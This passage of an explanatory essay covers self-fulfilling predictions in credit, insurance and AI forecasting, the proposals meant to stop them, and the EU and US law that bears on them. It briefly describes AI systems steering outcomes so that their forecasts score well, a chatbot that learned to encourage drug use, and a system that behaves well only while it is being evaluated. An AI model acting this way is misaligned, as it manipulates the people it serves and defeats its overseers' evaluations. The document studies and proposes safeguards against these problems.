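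*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to take that choice away from the predictor. Its training data would distinguish "an analyst wrote that the bank is sound" from "the bank is sound," so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training target is the probabilities that follow from a fixed data set and some initial assumptions. Neither training nor the choice of which saved version of the model to keep may depend on what happens when people use the predictions. Later results can enter only as ordinary records in a new data set for a separate training run.

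The predictor treats its own published forecast as an action whose effects it can predict. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the chance of y given the facts x, and "do(Q̃ = q)" means that somebody publishes q. In the bank-run example, the predictor would report that 10, 60 and 90 percent are all consistent. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, would then choose among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. That would be 10 percent. The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too much. The newspaper still influences the bank under this design, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

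Heitzig worries that any rule for picking one forecast leaves room for bias, and proposes publishing a range fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range extends from what would happen with no forecast to the consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. If the chance of a run would be 40 percent with no forecast, the newspaper would publish "10 to 40 percent." A variant that includes every consistent forecast would give 10 to 90 percent, which is even-handed but gives depositors very little information. Lenders also need a single interest rate, so someone would still have to choose a number within the range.

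Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which they define as one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set level even with the scaffold's safeguard in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards causing harm. But they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated in practice. The result also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse, and it requires someone to define the harm. They say that writing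 a definition that could withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably amount to solving AI alignment.

Neither 2026 paper trains a predictor. The experiments behind the other proposals used small networks and simulated people, so they show that a method can work as intended but provide little evidence about today's models.

### Greater capability and selection by results

Greater capability most weakens proposals that depend on anticipating how a system might influence people. A path-specific objective fails if the system finds a route of influence that its designers left out of the causal diagram. A penalty on preference shifts relies on a learned model of users, and a strong optimizer will tend to find shifts that the model misses.

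Scoring only hidden forecasts and making forecasters compete should remain more reliable as systems become more capable, because neither method rewards influence. A more capable system would get closer to the honest forecast, which scores highest. The first method still requires a sealed scoring process, and the second requires forecasters to have equal information. Using fixed records also gives no reward for influence, but the worry that a model will choose whichever forecast will score best is more serious for a system that can detect when it has been deployed. No scoring method guarantees that training will produce a system that optimizes only for its score.

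Choosing models by their deployed results can undo any of these methods, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loops did with myopic training. Suppose a lender trains two models on hidden forecasts only. By chance, one predicts that 83 percent of the group will repay and the other predicts 80. Among the borrowers whose forecasts the lender uses, 80.6 percent repay under the first model, and its error is 0.157, compared with 0.160 for the second. A manager who keeps the model with the lower error on those loans will keep the one that exaggerates. On the hidden loans, the accurate model has the lower error, 0.160 compared with 0.161. The protection lasts only if the lender selects models by the same protected score it used in training.

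That is a lot to ask of a business, which would have to ignore much of its evidence about how well its products work. Read strictly, Bengio and colleagues' rule would even stop a company from considering the harm its last predictor did to customers when choosing the next one, though the company could still change the scaffold. Hudson also lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering. If customers and investors reward the lender whose forecasts come true most often, they select for steering even if no developer does.

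## What law and market structure can limit

Companies that gain from steering their customers may stop only if somebody makes them. Most laws on scoring deal with consent, accuracy, explanation or discrimination, and a scorer can comply with all four while making people worse off. The lender in the earlier example predicts 10 percent repayment for a group in which 20 percent would repay. Its customers agreed to the credit check, and its forecast has a lower error than an honest one would. It can explain truthfully how it calculated the forecast, and the group need not share a race, sex or religion. Yet two more borrowers in every hundred default because of the forecast. A rule can address this kind of influence only if it requires somebody to find out how the score affects the people scored.

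### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses influence directly by banning some manipulative AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, list four conditions that must all hold:

1. A company or public body sells or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
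3. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently, or are meant to do so.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Manipulation can break the law even if nobody intends it. The Commission's examples include a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data and one that learns them because they earn better ratings from people. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained fits this description. It encouraged drug use among the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. But when a system tailors its manipulation, they may look at particular individuals, so a chatbot could break the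 law even if it treats the other 98 percent of users well.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a recommender that changes its users' tastes without anyone having planned it. One possible test is whether training rewarded the change or produced it by accident.

The ban will rarely apply to lenders and insurers, because they influence people mainly through prices, and a high price isn't a deception. Maria, who left her band to avoid a charge for late-night driving, knew exactly how much the charge was. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes many other cases. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, measured a slight shift toward seeking advice from a chatbot, which would almost certainly not qualify.

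### Social scoring and crime prediction

The Act also bans scoring people on their social behavior or personal characteristics over a period of time if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment out of proportion to the behavior. The European Commission notes that scoring can help to "steer good behaviour," and does not object to influence as such. An insurer may charge a driver more if a tracking device shows that she speeds and the increase is proportionate to the risk. A lender may score applicants on their income, expenses and debts. But a life insurer may not set premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank.

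A separate ban covers AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police could not, for example, predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The word "solely" leaves most courtroom tools outside the ban, because defendants have usually been charged on the basis of facts that can be checked. The Commission says that any additional facts must be "real, substantial and meaningful," so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by adding a token one. A tool that flagged defendants for blue hair alone would be illegal, but this ban might not cover one that also used the evidence in the case, even if the extra time flagged defendants spent in custody made its predictions come true.

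### Duties for credit and insurance scores

The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Act also classes some permitted systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, and many that predict reoffending. Systems that price car insurance are not on the list. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

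Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The accuracy duty could backfire if regulators judge lenders by average error, which can reward exaggerated forecasts. Comparing forecasts with actual repayment would expose the exaggeration but still miss a stable model.

Two other duties address the problem more directly. The developer of a system that keeps learning after its release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system learns from later. This covers one kind of feedback, though a lender that replaces a fixed model every year might argue that its system doesn't "keep learning." Lenders and insurers must also assess the likely harm to people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. That assessment could include defaults caused by high prices, but the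 Act doesn't require an experiment to count them.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bars companies from making important decisions about people by automated means alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) decided how this rule applies to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and said that lenders made the decisions.

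The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. An agency in SCHUFA's position now needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. Where the basis is consent or a contract, people can demand human review and contest the result. But a human reviewer can't tell from past repayments whether the score helped cause the defaults it predicted.

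A later case established how much a scorer must explain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation she could understand, which a complex formula would not provide. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

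This kind of explanation covers how a person's data affect her score, but not how the score affects her. The same GDPR provision entitles her to information about the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. A borrower might use it to ask whether a higher interest rate would make her more likely to default. However, the Austrian court hadn't asked about that part of the provision, and the CJEU didn't rule on it.

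### American notices and the General Motors order

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an "adverse action" notice. A car insurer that charges more because of a credit report must give this notice too. The notice includes the person's score if the company used it, the main factors that lowered it, and the credit bureau's name, and it explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision. SCHUFA argued the same about itself, but the European court rejected that argument.

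Such notices don't limit a score's influence and may increase it. A borrower who learns that she is using too much of her credit limit may pay down her debt or ask for a higher limit. The student borrowers who received emails about their FICO scores made fewer late payments, so some of this influence probably helps people. But a notice arrives after the decision and doesn't stop a lender from charging a price that makes default more likely.

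Drivers can't respond to a score they don't know about. The Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of using a misleading sign-up process for its Smart Driver feature and of selling, without drivers' consent, data on where and how they drove. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explains that data brokers such as LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk could then sell the data to car insurers. A driver might pay more for braking hard without learning that gentler braking would save her money, so she would lack the incentive that made monitored drivers safer in Jin and Vasserman's study.

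General Motors has ended Smart Driver, and the FTC finalized its order against the company in January 2026. The order bars the company for five years from giving data on drivers' locations or behavior to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes credit bureaus. For 20 years, the company must get consent before it collects or shares data from its cars, with some exceptions, and let customers obtain their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of most collection. The order binds General Motors but doesn't restrict how insurers use driving data they get with permission.

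### Separating scoring from intervention

The ride-sharing platform that Shmueli and Tafti imagined could make its forecasts come true because it both predicted drivers' behavior and sent them notifications. A separate forecasting company could not have pushed the drivers, and the platform would have gained nothing by pushing them toward someone else's forecasts. Regulators could require this separation more widely. For instance, they could bar companies that sell forecasts of default from setting credit limits, and ban bonuses for accurate forecasts for the staff who set those limits.

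Separation fails if decision-makers just follow the score. Suppose a credit bureau earns more when its forecasts are more accurate, and every lender bases its interest rates on them. The bureau can then gain by exaggerating its forecasts, just as it could if it set the rates itself. The developer of a court tool has much less of this power, because judges often ignore the score.

Separation can also remove influence that helps people. A car insurer pays for its customers' crashes, so it has a reason to fit a device that beeps when they brake too hard. A company paid only for accurate forecasts would have no reason to warn drivers.

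Dividing the work among several companies can also leave nobody answerable for the result. General Motors collected the data, brokers passed it on, and insurers set the prices, but drivers might not have known that anyone was scoring them. Any rule that separates scoring from decisions would therefore need something like the SCHUFA ruling, so that people can still challenge the company that calculates the score.

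### Keeping a score to its purpose

A simpler way to reduce a score's influence is to limit where companies may use it. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit scores to set premiums, so a missed card payment can't strain a driver's budget further by raising her premium.

Europe's ban on social scoring works in a similar way, but depends on whether the setting where data is used is related to the one where it was collected. An insurer could argue that credit records are relevant to car insurance because they help predict claims. A flat ban on using credit records avoids that argument, but insurers then set prices less precisely, so some low-risk drivers pay more.

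### Taking driving data to a rival

Hardt and colleagues' model suggests that competition limits a firm's power over people who can easily switch. A driver with two years of good data at one insurer can't switch easily if other insurers treat her as unknown. The GDPR gives people in Europe a right to move data they have provided from one company to another. Regulators interpret "provided" to include data recorded by a device, but not a score calculated from that data.

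Sharing could also discourage insurers from collecting the data. Suppose an insurer spends $60 to monitor a driver and later earns an extra $100 if the driver turns out to be safe. If rivals see the data and compete for safe drivers, that extra profit might fall to $20, less than the cost of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that made one insurer's monitoring data public and found that it would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off.

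Letting drivers choose whether to share their data should do less damage than sharing everyone's, since many wouldn't bother. But safe drivers have the most to gain from sharing, so other insurers might treat anyone who refused as a bad risk. A record that follows people from one company to another can also give a score more influence. American lenders already share credit records through the bureaus, which helps reliable borrowers switch lenders but makes it harder for people who have defaulted to start again.

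### How much of the formula to reveal

People need to know something about a formula to improve their scores, but the same knowledge can help them game it. Hard braking is a good example:

| What the insurer reveals | How a driver could improve | How she could game the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She has to guess what matters | She has to guess what matters |
| That hard braking counts | She keeps more distance from the car ahead | She speeds through a yellow light to avoid braking |
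| The full formula | She can also see which habit costs her most | She can also see that extra gentle braking offsets a hard stop |

For many scores, it seems a reasonable compromise to tell people which behaviors count but not how the score is calculated. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study did this, and its customers had fewer crashes while it monitored them. In the Kenyan phone experiment, participants with only limited information often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, so vague hints may not be enough.

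Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Tesla's customers could see that the company penalized hard braking at yellow lights, and after they complained, Tesla largely stopped doing so. When a formula is easy to game, a regulator could examine it in confidence, much as the European court prescribed for trade secrets. The scorer would then tell customers only which changes would improve their scores, and it could leave out those that wouldn't also improve the outcome.

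### Requiring holdout tests

None of the laws discussed here requires a holdout group, a small random group whose scores go unused, although one would provide the most direct evidence of influence. A regulator could require large scorers to keep such a group and publish how it differs from everyone else in error, spread and welfare. It could also require them to base any claim of accuracy on the holdout group, where they gain nothing by steering behavior. A lender would then have less reason to prefer a model that exaggerates.

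Smaller companies would struggle to find enough people for such a test, but they could pool their results. Twenty similar lenders running the same test could each supply about 1,600 of the 32,000 borrowers per group in the earlier estimate. Even then, each test would measure only that lender's influence, because its holdout group would still face higher prices and refusals elsewhere. To measure the influence of a credit score that the whole market uses, the bureau would have to withhold it from every lender, and the people in the holdout group would need another way to get a loan.

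Testing on live customers is also useful for more capable AI. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognize when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. A permanent holdout group makes this harder because the evaluation never ends and covers the system's ordinary work.
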